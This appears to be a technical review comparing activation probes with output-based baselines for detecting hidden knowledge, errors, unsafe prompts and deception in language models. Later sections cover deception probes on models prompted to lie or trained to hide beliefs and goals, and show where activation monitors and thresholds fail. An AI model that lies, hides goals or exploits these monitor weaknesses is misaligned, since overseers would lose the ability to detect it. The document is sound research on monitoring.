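The roughly 1,700 test questions came from EntityQuestions, a dataset built on the public database Wikidata. They are about who a person is married to, which company makes a product, which label represents a musician, or who wrote a book. Gekhman and colleagues chose these relations because the answers are hard to guess and each question has only one correct answer.

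The researchers tested the instruction-tuned versions of Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B and Gemma-2-9B. Each model first answered each question with greedy decoding, which picks the most likely token at every step, then produced 1,000 more answers by random sampling. On average, Wikidata's answer was missing from the samples for 64% of the questions, so the researchers added it. Another language model marked each answer as right or wrong.

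The probe had the highest average K in all 12 combinations of model and relation, and every difference was statistically significant. The average relative gap between the probe and the best output score was 14% for Llama, 48% for Mistral and 57% for Gemma. In a smaller experiment with Qwen3-32B, it was 12.5%.

The same absolute gain is a larger percentage when the baseline is lower. An increase in K from 0.50 to 0.70 is 40%, while a baseline of 0.70 would have to rise to 0.98 for the same percentage. Since K can't exceed 1, Gemma's average gap of 57% means that its best output score had a K below 0.64 on at least one relation, compared with 0.5 for random scores.

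The yes-probability was the best output score in every case. Llama's gap is small because its yes-probability did far better than its generation probabilities. The size of the gap therefore depends heavily on how well a model can check a proposed answer. In the verification task that Villuri and colleagues used, most of the gap was already in the logits.

### Why an increasing map can't close the gap

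K depends only on the order of the answers, so a strictly increasing map changes neither K nor AUROC. The ties that isotonic regression creates can only lower K. The definition of K therefore guarantees that the whole gap remains after recalibration.

K only compares answers to the same question, so applying a different increasing map to the scores for each question wouldn't change it. Nor does separating easy questions from hard ones raise K. *Certainty Is Not Just Correctness* (2026) gives an example of such separation using two questions with ten responses each. Nine responses to the first question are correct and all ten score 1, while one response to the second is correct and all ten score 0. The pooled AUROC is 0.9, but within each question it is 0.5, so the score is useless for choosing an answer. This kind of separation could partly explain many of the high AUROCs that researchers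 report for probes, but it can't explain the gap in K.

A correction can change K only if it treats answers to the same question differently. In the Volvo example, subtracting the length-normalised probability from the yes-probability raises K from 5/8 to 7/8, because it penalises "BMW" for being easy to generate. This rule was picked to suit one question and may well fail on others, but it shows that a combination of output scores can order answers better than any one of them alone. Researchers could use labelled examples to find a combination that works in general.

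### What a stronger output baseline might recover

The most important difference between the probe and the three output scores is that only the probe used labels. It was trained on 2,000 questions, each with one correct and one incorrect answer. The same examples could have been included in the prompt, used to train a classifier on the three output scores, or used to fine-tune the model, but the comparison includes none of these. In the 2023 study of queries and probes, fine-tuning on the labels made the model's answers more accurate than the probe.

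Gekhman and colleagues made sure that the probe didn't simply learn the facts from the labels. They removed training questions that also appeared in the test set, and for marriages they prevented a person from being the subject of a question in one set and the answer in the other. They also trained classifiers on the words of the question and answer, or on the average of the model's input embeddings. These were right 49% to 51% of the time on balanced test pairs, compared with 64.0% for a probe on Qwen3-32B. The probe could still have learned from the labels which features of the activations matter for this task, an advantage the yes-probability didn't have.

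Answer length strongly affects the generation probability. If every token has a probability of 0.5, a one-token answer gets 0.5 and a four-token answer gets 0.0625. The length-normalised score corrects this case, but it can't correct for a name that is unusual for other reasons. Wording matters too, because "Volvo" and "Volvo Buses" split the same probability and K requires both to score higher than every wrong answer.

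The way the researchers collected candidates adds to this handicap. Most wrong answers are on the list because the model generated them, while Wikidata's answer is often there only because someone added it, in which case its generation probability is almost certainly low. These problems affect the yes-probability less directly, because it doesn't measure how likely the model is to write the answer. The reported gaps are relative to the yes-probability, so length and wording probably don't explain much of them.

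The prompt is a more serious concern. Gekhman and colleagues say that they didn't optimise their question-answering prompts and that a carefully written one might do significantly better. They measured the yes-probability with one prompt that had no solved examples. A constant preference for option "A" wouldn't affect K, but a clearer prompt could change the order of the answers. The yes-probability is still a strong type of output score. Stated confidence performed poorly in their early tests, and *Confidence Improves Self-Consistency in LLMs* (2025) also found the yes-probability more useful than stated confidence for weighting several answers to one question.

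The models also answered without reasoning first. In tests of 13 models, *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026) found that reasoning recovered 40% to 65% of the facts that models had encoded but couldn't recall directly. That study inferred what was encoded from the models' behaviour, so its percentages can't be converted into K, but they suggest that direct answers can badly understate what a model's outputs can convey. A baseline that let the models reason first would need more computation than the probe.

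All of this could make the true gap smaller than 40%, but the gap could also be larger, because the internal function was one linear probe on one layer and a better one might order more pairs correctly. The probe beat three reasonable output scores that used no labels, but under the paper's definition, a model has hidden knowledge only if the probe would beat every possible output score.

### Correct answers that never appeared in 1,000 samples

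For 56% of the questions, all 1,000 sampled answers were wrong. When Gekhman and colleagues added the correct answer, the probe ranked it above every wrong one in about a sixth of these cases, or 9% of all questions. For 7.2% of all questions, the model generated no correct answer and gave Wikidata's answer a probability below 0.01, but still had full knowledge according to the probe.

"Never generated" here means rare, since an answer with a probability of 0.001 has a 37% chance of being absent from 1,000 samples. But a developer who relies on sampling would still miss it, and a better method of choosing among the samples wouldn't help.

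The probe may not have recognised the fact in all of these cases. The added answer was a standard Wikidata name, while the model had generated the competing answers. In the training data, the correct answers were greedy outputs that exactly matched Wikidata's, and the incorrect ones were sampled at a high temperature, which produces more erratic text. The probe could therefore have learned to favour well-formed standard names. The results from classifiers that saw only words and embeddings make a simple version of this explanation unlikely, but adding a wrong name from Wikidata and measuring how often the probe ranks it first would be a more direct check.

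The researchers also used the probe to choose one of the sampled answers:

| | Llama-3-8B | Mistral-7B | Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relative gap in K | 14% | 48% | 57% |
| Accuracy of the greedy answer | 22.1% | 18.8% | 22.7% |
| Accuracy of the answer with the highest generation probability | 23.6% | 20.0% | 23.2% |
| Accuracy of the answer with the highest probe score | 25.4% | 22.0% | 23.7% |
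| The same, with Wikidata's answer always available | 34.5% | 33.9% | 27.6% |

Gemma has by far the largest gap relative to Llama but benefits least from the probe, which beats the generation probability by only half a point. Answer selection depends only on whether the top-ranked answer is correct, while K is the share of correct-wrong pairs in which the correct answer ranks higher. For example, the ranking (correct, wrong, wrong, wrong, correct) selects a correct answer but has a K of only 3/6, while (wrong, correct, correct, wrong, wrong) selects a wrong answer but has a K of 4/6.

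The comparison also leaves out the yes-probability, which was the best output score for ordering pairs, so we don't know whether any of the improvement in accuracy required the activations.

### What the labels teach a probe

A probe trained on ordinary labelled answers may never learn to compare answers to the same question. Models are more often right on questions they know, so the probe can do well by recognising familiar questions. Gekhman and colleagues tried to prevent this by training on questions the model had answered correctly and pairing each correct answer with an incorrect one. A probe that only detected familiarity would score both answers in a pair similarly, so it couldn't tell which was correct. The researchers didn't test how much this choice of training data contributed to their result.

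Xi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence*, trained a probe on the ordinary kind of label, whether an answer is correct, using answers to 10,000 trivia questions. They tested it on four factual datasets. On EntityQuestions, the source of Gekhman and colleagues' questions, the probe for Qwen3-14B had a pooled AUROC of 0.913, compared with 0.812 for stated confidence. But when they compared only answers to the same question, the probe's AUROC was 0.650 for Qwen3-14B and 0.637 for Ministral-3-8B. The probe did no better than counting how often each answer appeared among the samples, which requires no access to the activations.

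Besides using different labels from the other study, Xi and colleagues used reasoning models and read the activations just before the answer, where a probe may have less information about which answer is coming. Their result still shows that a high pooled AUROC is weak evidence that a probe can pick the right answer, and that output baselines should include answer frequency. Even a probe that reads finished answers may add little. In *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026), a probe chose correctly for 27 of 32 questions, compared with 24 for a selector that used only surface features.

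### Other models' activations as a baseline

A probe's success also doesn't show that it detects something specific to the model. It might detect that a question is obscure, which the activations of any competent model would reveal. *Masked by Consensus* (Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues, 2026) tested this by training probes to predict whether a model would answer a question correctly. One probe was trained on that model's own activations, and others on the activations of different models given the same question.

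The targets were Gemma-2-9B, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B, and the researchers also used an embedding model, which turns text into numbers for search and comparison, as an outside source. Three datasets tested facts (Mintaka, TriviaQA and HotPotQA) and two tested mathematics (MATH and GSM1K). The probes read the last token of the question, before the model had written anything. These are the differences in AUROC between a model's own activations and the best outside source, averaged over layers, with the range across datasets:

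| Target model | Facts, all questions | Facts, disagreements | Mathematics, all questions | Mathematics, disagreements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | +0.017 to +0.021 | +0.023 to +0.034 | −0.025 to −0.006 | −0.035 to −0.010 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | −0.012 to +0.002 | +0.018 to +0.032 | −0.014 to −0.005 | −0.011 to +0.012 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | −0.010 to −0.005 | +0.015 to +0.016 | −0.011 to 0.000 | −0.060 to −0.004 |

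On the full test sets, only Gemma's own activations had an advantage. Ashuach and colleagues don't count this as special access, because Gemma's activations were usually also the best at predicting the other models' success.

Agreement between the models may have hidden a real advantage of using a model's own activations. On the factual datasets, two models were both right or both wrong on about 80% of the questions, so a probe that detects whether Gemma will succeed also predicts Llama's success fairly well. A second test used the same probes, without retraining, on only the questions where one model was right and the other wrong. On these questions, a model's own activations predicted its success significantly better than another model's did in all nine factual comparisons, but not in mathematics.

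Ashuach and colleagues summarise the factual advantage as about 5%. This is the share of the distance between the outside probe's AUROC and a perfect score that the model's own activations cover:

share = (AUROC_own − AUROC_other) / (1 − AUROC_other).

For Gemma on TriviaQA, the difference of 0.034 is a relative difference of 6.8%, which implies an AUROC of about 0.50 for the outside probe and 0.53 for the model's own. Across the nine comparisons, the same calculation gives AUROCs of roughly 0.50 to 0.57 for probes on a model's own activations. The advantage is statistically reliable, but even the better probe is not much better than guessing on these questions.

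Averaging over layers understates how large the effect can be, because the advantage is close to zero in early layers and grows with depth. This pattern is what we'd expect if the advantage came from the model retrieving a fact. With the best layer, and with Qwen3-32B added as another outside source, the advantage for the original three models ranged from 0.030 to 0.081, or about 9% of the remaining distance on average.

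Testing only on cases where the models disagree also puts the outside probe at a disadvantage. A probe on Gemma's activations may predict Llama's success partly by detecting Gemma's own success. That signal helps when the models agree, but it makes the probe's predictions worse when they disagree, because Gemma is then right exactly when Llama is wrong. Some of the gap may come from this effect instead of from extra information in Llama's activations. Even then, Gemma's activations would have to contain a signal specific to Gemma, so some evidence for model-specific information would remain.

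The result is less certain for mathematics than for facts. The GSM1K comparisons used only 142 to 216 disagreements, too few to detect an advantage of 0.02. MATH had more than 2,500 disagreements for each pair of models and still showed no advantage, which is better evidence that other models can detect the difficulty of a mathematical problem.

These percentages can't be compared with the 40% in *Inside-Out*, which measures an advantage over the model's own outputs. Ashuach and colleagues had no output baseline, so they don't show whether a model's yes-probability would have predicted its success equally well. Their probes also take only the question as input, so they give every answer to it the same score. Such a probe would have a K of zero under Gekhman and colleagues' definition, with ties counted as failures, however well it predicted the model's success.

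A probe on a model's activations can outperform the model's own outputs without outperforming a probe on another model's activations, and the reverse is also possible. Yang and colleagues' probe predicted Qwen3-8B's success on MATH better than the model's recalibrated outputs did, but another model's activations might have worked just as well. For facts, a model's activations could contain information that no other model has, and the model's own yes-probability could convey all of it.

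## Correctness probes against a judge's yes-probability at a fixed review budget

A developer who can check only one answer in twenty needs a score that ranks wrong answers lowest. Gulati and Wunder tested whether a probe does this better than the model's own probability that its answer is correct. Both methods had to flag the same number of answers, so neither could gain from a better threshold. With 5% of answers reviewed, the probe caught more errors in all six experiments.

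### Two scores from one judging pass

Gemma 3 12B, Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B each solved the test problems from two mathematics datasets, GSM8K and the harder MATH. Each model then judged each of its own solutions in response to a prompt that asked for a YES or NO verdict. The output baseline is the model's yes-probability for that verdict.

The probe uses activations from the same pass, at the last token before the verdict. Each attention layer has many heads, which gather information from earlier tokens in parallel. Gulati and Wunder ranked the heads by how well each separated right answers from wrong ones in the training data, and kept the best 32. They trained a small neural network on those heads' outputs, using about 7,000 labelled answers for each combination of model and dataset. The final score is the average output of five such networks.

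With a 5% budget, each method flags the 5% of answers it scores lowest, and recalibrating the yes-probability with a strictly increasing map wouldn't change which answers those are. Gulati and Wunder first tried fitting a threshold for each method on the training data so that both had the same precision. They abandoned this because the precisions might not stay equal on the test data.

They also checked that the yes-probability baseline wasn't unfairly weak. Between 68% and 96% of the yes-probabilities were within 0.02 of 0 or 1, which could have left the order of many answers to chance. But the values differed in later decimals, and at most two answers were tied at the 5% cut-off. Calculating the yes-probability from only the 20 most likely tokens, as a commercial provider might supply, changed the AUROC by less than 0.0001.

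The judge's written verdict is a much weaker baseline than its yes-probability. For Qwen2.5 on GSM8K, the written verdict had an AUROC of 0.582, compared with 0.873 for the yes-probability and 0.858 for the probe. Averaged over the six experiments, the probe's AUROC is 0.275 higher than the written verdict's but only 0.072 higher than the yes-probability's. About three quarters of the probe's apparent advantage therefore disappears when the baseline is the yes-probability.

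### How AUROC averages over budgets

Recall here means the share of all wrong answers that a method flags. Unlike AUROC, it depends on the review budget, but the two have an exact relation. *Threshold Choice Methods* (2011) explains the relation without calculus.

Suppose we pick the review budget uniformly at random from 0% to 100%. This is equivalent to picking a random answer and flagging every answer that scores below it. Let π be the share of answers that are wrong.

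- With probability π, the picked answer is wrong. On average, half of the wrong answers score below it.
- With probability 1 − π, the picked answer is right. The share of wrong answers that score below it is, on average, the AUROC, because AUROC is the chance that a random right answer outscores a random wrong one.

Adding the two cases gives

average recall over all budgets = π/2 + (1 − π) · AUROC.

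On GSM8K, 8.1% of Qwen2.5's answers were wrong. The formula gives an average recall of 82.9% for the probe and 84.3% for the yes-probability, so the yes-probability looks slightly better. But this average weights an 80% budget as heavily as a 5% budget, and few developers would review 80% of a model's answers. Budgets up to 5% make up only a twentieth of the average. Raising the probe's recall by 9.3 points at all of them would raise its average by less than half a point, and lowering its recall by half a point at the other budgets would cancel the gain.

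### Errors caught at 5% review

| Model and dataset | Wrong answers | Recall, yes-probability | Recall, probe | Gain (points) | Highest possible recall | Probe's lead in AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3, GSM8K | 6.1% | 26.3% | 48.8% | 22.5 | 82.5% | +0.030 |
| Qwen2.5, GSM8K | 8.1% | 30.8% | 40.2% | 9.3 | 61.7% | −0.015 |
| Llama 3.1, GSM8K | 17.8% | 12.0% | 22.7% | 10.7 | 27.9% | +0.116 |
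| Gemma 3, MATH | 18.4% | 20.0% | 25.4% | 5.5 | 27.2% | +0.092 |
| Qwen2.5, MATH | 27.0% | 15.7% | 17.0% | 1.3 | 18.5% | +0.040 |
| Llama 3.1, MATH | 49.4% | 8.0% | 10.1% | 2.1 | 10.1% | +0.169 |

All six gains in recall are statistically significant, and the probe has the higher AUROC in five experiments. In the sixth, Qwen2.5 on GSM8K, the difference in AUROC could be due to chance (95% confidence interval −0.048 to 0.017). The probe still caught about 43 of the 107 errors in that experiment by flagging 66 answers, while the yes-probability caught 33.

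The budget partly explains the small gains on MATH. Llama got almost half of the MATH problems wrong, so even a perfect error detector could catch only 10.1% of its errors by flagging 5% of its answers. The probe reached that limit because practically all of the 223 answers it flagged were wrong, compared with about 177 of those flagged using the yes-probability.

Gulati and Wunder also calculate how many errors remain among the answers that nobody reviews. If R is the recall and b the budget, the error rate among those answers is

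π(1 − R) / (1 − b).

The probe lowers this rate from 4.7% to 3.3% for Gemma on GSM8K. The largest reduction in the six experiments is 2.0 points, for Llama on GSM8K.

The probe's advantage depends on the review budget. At 10%, only four of the six gains are statistically significant. At 20%, the probe has no clear lead on GSM8K for Gemma or Qwen2.5, though it stays ahead for Llama and on MATH.

A better score can also save computation. In a separate GSM8K experiment, each model made five new attempts at the 10% of problems with the lowest scores, followed by a majority vote. For Llama, choosing these problems with the probe gave an accuracy 1.22 points higher than choosing them with the yes-probability. For Gemma, the two methods gave the same accuracy. A wrong answer alone doesn't make a problem worth repeating, since the model may get it wrong again.

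### What the labels and the visible text contribute

The probes' gains can't come from calibration, but they could come from training on labelled answers. Each probe had thousands of these, while the yes-probability uses none. Gulati and Wunder acknowledge that a fairer comparison would train the same kind of classifier on the yes-probability and other information from the output.

Such a classifier could learn from surface features of the solutions. A detector trained only on seven such features, including the solution's length, the number of digits and arithmetic symbols, and the size of the final answer, had AUROCs of 0.717 to 0.802. For Llama, it outperformed the yes-probability on both GSM8K (0.717 against 0.697) and MATH (0.780 against 0.696).

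The probe seems to use more than these features. When Gulati and Wunder removed everything in the activations that a linear function of the seven features could predict, the probe's AUROC fell by only 0.012 to 0.035 and was still above that of the yes-probability in four of the six experiments. But this doesn't show that the probe would beat the yes-probability and the surface features combined. So the 1.3 to 22.5 points are what remains after recalibration, and a baseline trained on the same labels might reduce them further.

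### Ranking on a new dataset

The probe's advantage mostly disappeared when Gulati and Wunder trained it on one dataset and tested it on the other. Its AUROC was 0.040 to 0.270 lower than that of a probe trained on the target dataset. In five of six cases, it ranked the answers worse than the yes-probability did, which needed no training. The exception was Llama's probe trained on MATH and tested on GSM8K, where the probe's AUROC was 0.060 higher than the yes-probability's.

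The runs on the two datasets also differed in the numerical precision of the model's weights and the maximum length of its solutions, so the change of problems may not explain all of the loss. Still, a new threshold wouldn't repair these losses, because they are in ranking. Without labelled answers from the new task, the yes-probability is the safer choice here.

### Thresholds set on other data

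A fixed review budget works when a developer can collect a batch of answers and rank them. A monitor that screens each request as it arrives needs a threshold, and the threshold may fail on new data even if the ranking doesn't.

*What Do Compliance Detectors Read?* (2026) tested an activation-based detector across 20 domains, fitting the direction and threshold in one domain and applying them in another. The AUROC was nearly as high across domains as within them, but AUROC doesn't measure whether a threshold transfers. Thresholds meant to give 5% false positives gave a median of 7%, and 26% to 31% at the 95th percentile of domain pairs.

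The same problem appears in *Train Once, Transfer Where?* (2026), which tested detectors of unsafe prompts. A threshold set for 5% false alarms on one collection of harmless prompts flagged 27% to 31% of the harmless prompts in XSTest, which deliberately contain alarming words. Resetting the threshold on other harmless XSTest prompts brought the rate back to about 5%, as it would for any score. At that rate, a probe trained on a different model caught 50.7% of unsafe prompts, while a simpler method based on the difference between class averages caught 81.1%.

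Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, trained probes on XSTest to detect harmful requests in four models, then tested them on another benchmark, OR-Bench. A threshold that caught 90% of the unsafe XSTest prompts caught only 19% to 34% of the toxic OR-Bench prompts, because the toxic prompts received lower scores. Tsatsos concludes that the threshold needs recalibration on each new dataset. Often a probe's ranking also gets worse on new data, which recalibrating the threshold does not fix.

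Recalibration would solve only part of this problem. The probes' AUROCs were 0.878 to 0.931 on XSTest but 0.669 to 0.840 on OR-Bench. If the scores are normal with equal variance, a new threshold that caught 90% of the toxic prompts in OR-Bench would also flag about 45% to 75% of the harmless ones that sound dangerous. A classifier using only the prompts' text had an AUROC of 0.640 there, so the activations added only 0.03 for the weakest probe.

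*The Entanglement Wall* (2026) found an even larger error after refitting the threshold. Its probes separated harmful from harmless requests almost perfectly in the original data (AUROC 0.996 to 0.999), but they wrongly flagged 48 to 69 of 70 harmless requests that were each closely matched to a harmful one. Choosing a new threshold with labels from such pairs still left an error of 0.229 to 0.329. These results make it risky to blame a probe's failure on its threshold without refitting the threshold and measuring again.

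It also matters whether a developer counts false alarms per attempt or per task. Gao (2026), in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, monitored an AI agent that attempted each task ten times. If each harmless attempt has an independent 5% chance of triggering an alarm, ten attempts have a 40% chance of triggering at least one. Limiting false alarms to 5% of tasks therefore requires a much higher threshold. One activation monitor had an AUROC of 0.922 for individual attempts, but at the threshold meant to meet this limit, it caught none of the 38 tasks with an unsafe attempt. Two other monitors, with thresholds meant to give 10% false alarms, had false alarm rates of 18.7% and 20.0%.

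Gao also calculates how many harmless cases a developer needs to set a threshold reliably. Suppose the threshold is the highest score among m harmless cases. The true false-alarm rate will exceed 5% only if all m cases fell outside the top 5% of scores, which has a probability of 0.95^m. Getting this probability below 5% takes 59 independent cases. With fewer, the developer can't be 95% confident that the threshold meets the 5% limit, even if the AUROC is high.

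### Different threshold rules for different methods

Researchers sometimes choose thresholds differently for the methods they compare, even on the same data. *Hallucination Is Linearly Decodable from Mid-Layer Hidden States in Quantized LLMs* (Aiersilan, 2026) tested probes on three models and four datasets of true and false answers. The probes used a fixed threshold of 0.5, while the other methods used the threshold that maximised Youden's J, the hit rate minus the false-alarm rate.

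This rule favours the baselines, so it can't explain why the probes did better. The probes' accuracy was 80% to 99%, while methods based on sampling several answers stayed between 49% and 56%. AUROC was at least 0.904 for the probes and at most 0.541 for the sampling methods.

The design of the test explains the gap better. Aiersilan paired a true and a false answer to each prompt and gave the probe the activations for each answer. The sampling methods received only the prompt and measured how much the model's own answers to it varied. Because they had no information about which supplied answer they were scoring, an AUROC near 0.5 was almost inevitable. Aiersilan points out this mismatch and doesn't treat the result as evidence that sampling methods are weak in general. The model's yes-probability for each supplied answer would have been a fairer baseline, but the comparison didn't include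 it.

### Deception probes at a 1% false-positive rate

In 2025, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues trained linear probes to detect strategic deception and reported that the probes caught at least 96% of deceptive responses at a 1% false-positive rate. Cooney repeated the work and found a discrepancy in the code that set the threshold, and correcting it lowered the share caught to 73.2%. Because the correction concerns the threshold, it doesn't make the probes' ranking of responses any worse, but they miss far more lies than the original figure suggested.

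Cooney set the thresholds for a new comparison so that 1% of a model's responses to ordinary instructions, from a dataset called Alpaca, counted as lies. That doesn't guarantee a 1% false-positive rate on honest answers to other kinds of question. The comparison included the 2025 probe and a new one that reads the activations when the model answers "did you lie?". It also included an output-based classifier, which asks the model 50 unrelated yes-or-no questions after its response and uses the answer margins. These are the median results for models that Cooney prompted to lie and for models trained to hide a belief:

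| Detector | AUROC, prompted | Balanced accuracy, prompted | AUROC, trained | Balanced accuracy, trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 probe | 0.91 | 0.85 | 0.75 | 0.52 |
| "Did you lie?" probe | 0.87 | 0.81 | 0.75 | 0.65 |
| Output-based classifier | 0.93 | 0.85 | 0.62 | 0.50 |

On prompted lies, the output-based classifier ranked responses at least as well as the probes did, but unlike most output baselines, it had learned from labelled examples. On the trained models, both probes ranked responses better than the classifier did, so thresholds alone don't explain their advantage there.

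The two probes have the same median AUROC on the trained models, but their balanced accuracies differ by 13 points. If scores are normally distributed with equal variance, an AUROC of 0.75 allows a balanced accuracy of up to about 0.68. The "did you lie?" probe came close to that, while the 2025 probe was barely better than guessing. Most of the difference probably comes from where the Alpaca threshold fell. Accuracy at one threshold is a poor measure of what the activations contain, as it was for the medical probes, whose best thresholds varied with writing style.

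A language model that read the written reasoning did best on the trained models, with a balanced accuracy of 0.82. But Cooney had selected responses whose reasoning revealed the hidden belief, which made the lies easier for this detector to find.

More training data can make probes competitive with strong text-only detectors. In *Telling FIBS*, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) trained probes on up to about 153,000 labelled transcripts to detect deceptive behaviour by AI agents. On two benchmarks, their best probes had AUROCs of 0.987 and 0.980, compared with 0.977 and 0.976 for the best language models that read the agent's actions but not its reasoning. The lead is small, and some of it may again come from training on labels, since the language models were only prompted. The probes take far less compute to run.

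Another of their tests makes a stronger case for reading activations. Two models denied having the same hidden goal, but only one was lying. After the researchers removed the written reasoning so that the transcripts had the same structure, a probe distinguished the lies from the honest denials with an AUROC of 0.995. With a threshold set on data like its training data, it caught 94% of the lies with 3% false positives. A monitor that reads only the denial can't match this at any threshold, because the same words are true for one model and false for the other. The models' token probabilities might still differ, so the result is stronger evidence against text-only baselines than against output baselines in general.

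## Steering that changes how readily a model says yes

Steering can make a language model act on more of the requests that call for action, but adding a constant to one answer's logit may do the same. Dong and colleagues compared the two methods on 20 combinations of model and benchmark, using fifty labelled examples to set the size of each adjustment. The constant did at least as well as steering in 19 of the 20. The study also measured separately how well models recognise that action is needed and how readily they act, which shows which of the two steering changed.

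### Why a constant push can act like a bias

To build a steering direction, researchers often average a model's activations over texts that have some property and subtract the average over texts that don't. They can also train a probe and use its weights. If w is the direction, h the activations at one layer and λ the strength, steering is the change

h → h + λw.

Steering adds the same vector λw for every question. If the researcher adds it after the last layer, where the answer margin is m = u · h, the new margin is m + λ(u · w). The extra term doesn't depend on the question, so steering shifts all the margins equally relative to the threshold and leaves their order unchanged. But most researchers steer at an earlier layer, and the remaining layers can make the same vector change each question's margin by a different amount. Steering can then improve or worsen the ranking, and researchers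 have to test whether it did.

Shi, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *To Call or Not to Call*, chose a steering strength that would exactly cancel a bias. They studied six models on When2Call, a benchmark about when to call a software tool, where the models called tools too often. They identified features of the activations that go with calling and with not calling, and took the difference x between the average strengths of the two groups. They then fitted

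P(call) = σ(βx + β₀),

where σ is the logistic function. In every model β₀ was positive, so the model favoured calling even when the two groups were equally active. Adding −β₀/β to x turns βx + β₀ into βx, which is the same as subtracting β₀ from the log-odds of a call. Steering by this amount raised accuracy on requests that needed no call by 4 to 17 points in five of the six models, and overall accuracy by up to 5 points. The zero point of x is somewhat arbitrary because it depends on which features are in each group. A positive β₀ therefore doesn't prove that a model calls too often, but the benchmark's labels do.

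Directions that are supposed to represent truth have the same ambiguity. In *The Truth Was Never Gone*, Jayabahu (2026) gave models a secret bit to report truthfully to an ally and falsely to a rival. A probe trained on both kinds of conversation could read the bit perfectly at the final layer (AUROC 1.000). Jayabahu then steered a model told to lie along such a probe's direction. The rival got a true answer in 37% to 52% of cases when the bit was 1, depending on the steering strength, but never when it was 0. The model may use this direction to represent the bit, or the push may just make it favour one answer. Jayabahu points out that adding the same push on every trial can't separate these explanations. A direction that predicted the bit less accurately moved that rate over a much wider range, from 16% to 93%, so a probe's accuracy is a poor predictor of how steering along its direction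 will affect the model.

### Tool questions with evidence scored by rule

To tell whether a model acts too readily, one needs a scale for how strongly the facts favour acting. Dong and colleagues built such a scale from questions about physical tools. Each question describes an object in an abnormal state and a person who uses a tool on it, and asks whether that is a wise choice. The state is a number v, with 0 as normal, and the tool changes it by t. The evidence for acting is how much closer to normal the tool brings the object:

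ΔU = |v| − |v + t|.

The right answer is yes if ΔU is above zero. A very dry room has v = −2 and a humidifier adds 2, so ΔU is 2. In a dangerously wet room, where v = 3, the same humidifier has a ΔU of −2. Many of the questions come in groups of four like this one:

| | Humidifier (wets by 2) | Industrial dehumidifier (dries by 3) |
|---|---|---|
| Very dry room | Yes, +2 | No, −3 |
| Dangerously wet room | No, −2 | Yes, +3 |

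The right answer for each tool depends on the state of the room, so a model can't do well just by knowing what a humidifier is for. Language models estimated what each tool does, and a rule computed the answers. The answer is yes for half of the 1,880 questions.

Dong and colleagues then fitted a logistic curve to each model's rate of answering yes:

P(yes) = σ(a(ΔU − τ)).

The slope a measures sensitivity, and the crossing point τ, where the curve reaches 50%, is the criterion. With a = 0.5 and τ = 2, a model says yes to half of the questions with a score of +2 and to 12% of those with a score of −2. This model is conservative because it needs stronger evidence to say yes than the rule requires.

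Across 44 open models, sensitivity mostly grew with size within a family. It rose, for example, from 0.34 for Qwen3-4B to 0.58 for Qwen3-32B. The criterion depended more on the particular model. When models answered without written reasoning, 18 of the 21 whose criterion the researchers could estimate well were conservative. But two same-size releases of Mistral-Small-24B had criteria of +2.18 and −1.10.

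The curve describes the models only roughly. Their yes-rates jumped between scores of −1 and 0 and were flat on either side, so they responded to whether a tool does harm but not to how much it helps. The rate never reached 50% in 9 of the 21 models, so their τ values are extrapolations. τ also follows the ratio c/d′ almost exactly (r = 0.999), so a conservative model that becomes more sensitive will have a lower τ even if c stays the same. Dong and colleagues therefore use only the sign of τ and the order in which it ranks the models.

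Some of the conservatism was just a preference for the word "No". When asked instead whether using the tool was a mistake, three Qwen3.5 models and GLM-4-32B still mostly answered no, which now meant that the person should use it. The other 12 of the 16 models in this test remained conservative after a correction for this preference.

### Steering on When2Call

For the steering direction, Dong and colleagues trained a probe to predict a model's own yes-or-no answers to the tool questions from its activations 60% of the way through the network. The probe didn't use the correct answers, so its direction reflects the model's tendency to say yes, whether or not yes is right. They added this direction while five models worked on 600 When2Call examples, half of which needed a tool call:

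| Model | Share of examples with a call | Criterion c | Change in accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0.56 → 0.60 | −0.18 → −0.32 | −2.2 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 0.47 → 0.50 | +0.10 → +0.01 | +0.5 |
| gemma-2-9b | 0.24 → 0.29 | +0.78 → +0.59 | +0.2 |
| Mistral-24B | 0.37 → 0.55 | +0.39 → −0.13 | −3.2 |
| phi-4 | 0.57 → 0.59 | −0.30 → −0.33 | −3.8 |

All five criteria moved towards acting, but this doesn't show that sensitivity stayed the same. The researchers considered only steering strengths that kept d′ within 25% of its original value, and chose the one with the lowest c. This rule guaranteed some stability in d′, but the tolerance is wide. At c = 0, a drop in d′ from 1.2 to 0.9 is within the limit but lowers accuracy from 72.6% to 67.4%.

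Mistral-24B probably lost some sensitivity (d′). On balanced data with equal variances, accuracy is highest when the criterion (c) is zero, and steering moved this model's criterion closer to zero. If d′ had stayed constant, accuracy should have risen slightly, but it fell by 3.2 points. Phi-4's 3.8-point loss is also too large to be explained by its small change in criterion.

The shift itself was more robust. When Dong and colleagues chose the steering strength on half of the examples and measured c on the other half, c shifted by almost the same amount as before in four of the five models. The fifth, phi-4, had a small shift that was no longer reliable. In a wider test, 11 of 16 models became significantly more ready to call a tool. Only four of those 11 also passed the other checks, which compared the direction with random ones of the same length and removed any overlap with directions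 for refusal and sycophancy.

### Models trained to imitate their steered copies

Dong and colleagues tested sensitivity more strongly by training four models to imitate their own steered copies. On 940 of the tool questions, they adjusted a small set of added weights until the unsteered model gave nearly the same answer probabilities as the steered one. On the other 940 questions, τ moved towards acting in all four models, and a did not change significantly in any of them. The choice of steering strength had again favoured stable sensitivity on the tool questions, so the results on six outside benchmarks are more informative.

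On those benchmarks, c moved towards acting in all 23 combinations with usable results. The AUC of the answer margin, which the researchers could calculate on five of the benchmarks, changed by at most 0.012, and statistical tests ruled out changes larger than 0.02. Imitating a steered copy therefore changed the threshold but barely changed how well the models ranked the cases.

Using AUC instead of d′ helps this test because d′ is unreliable when the scores for the two classes have different spreads. This is the case on QuestBench, where the task is to judge whether a problem contains enough information to solve it. On that benchmark, Qwen3-8B's d′ rose by 0.72 while its AUC fell by 0.012.

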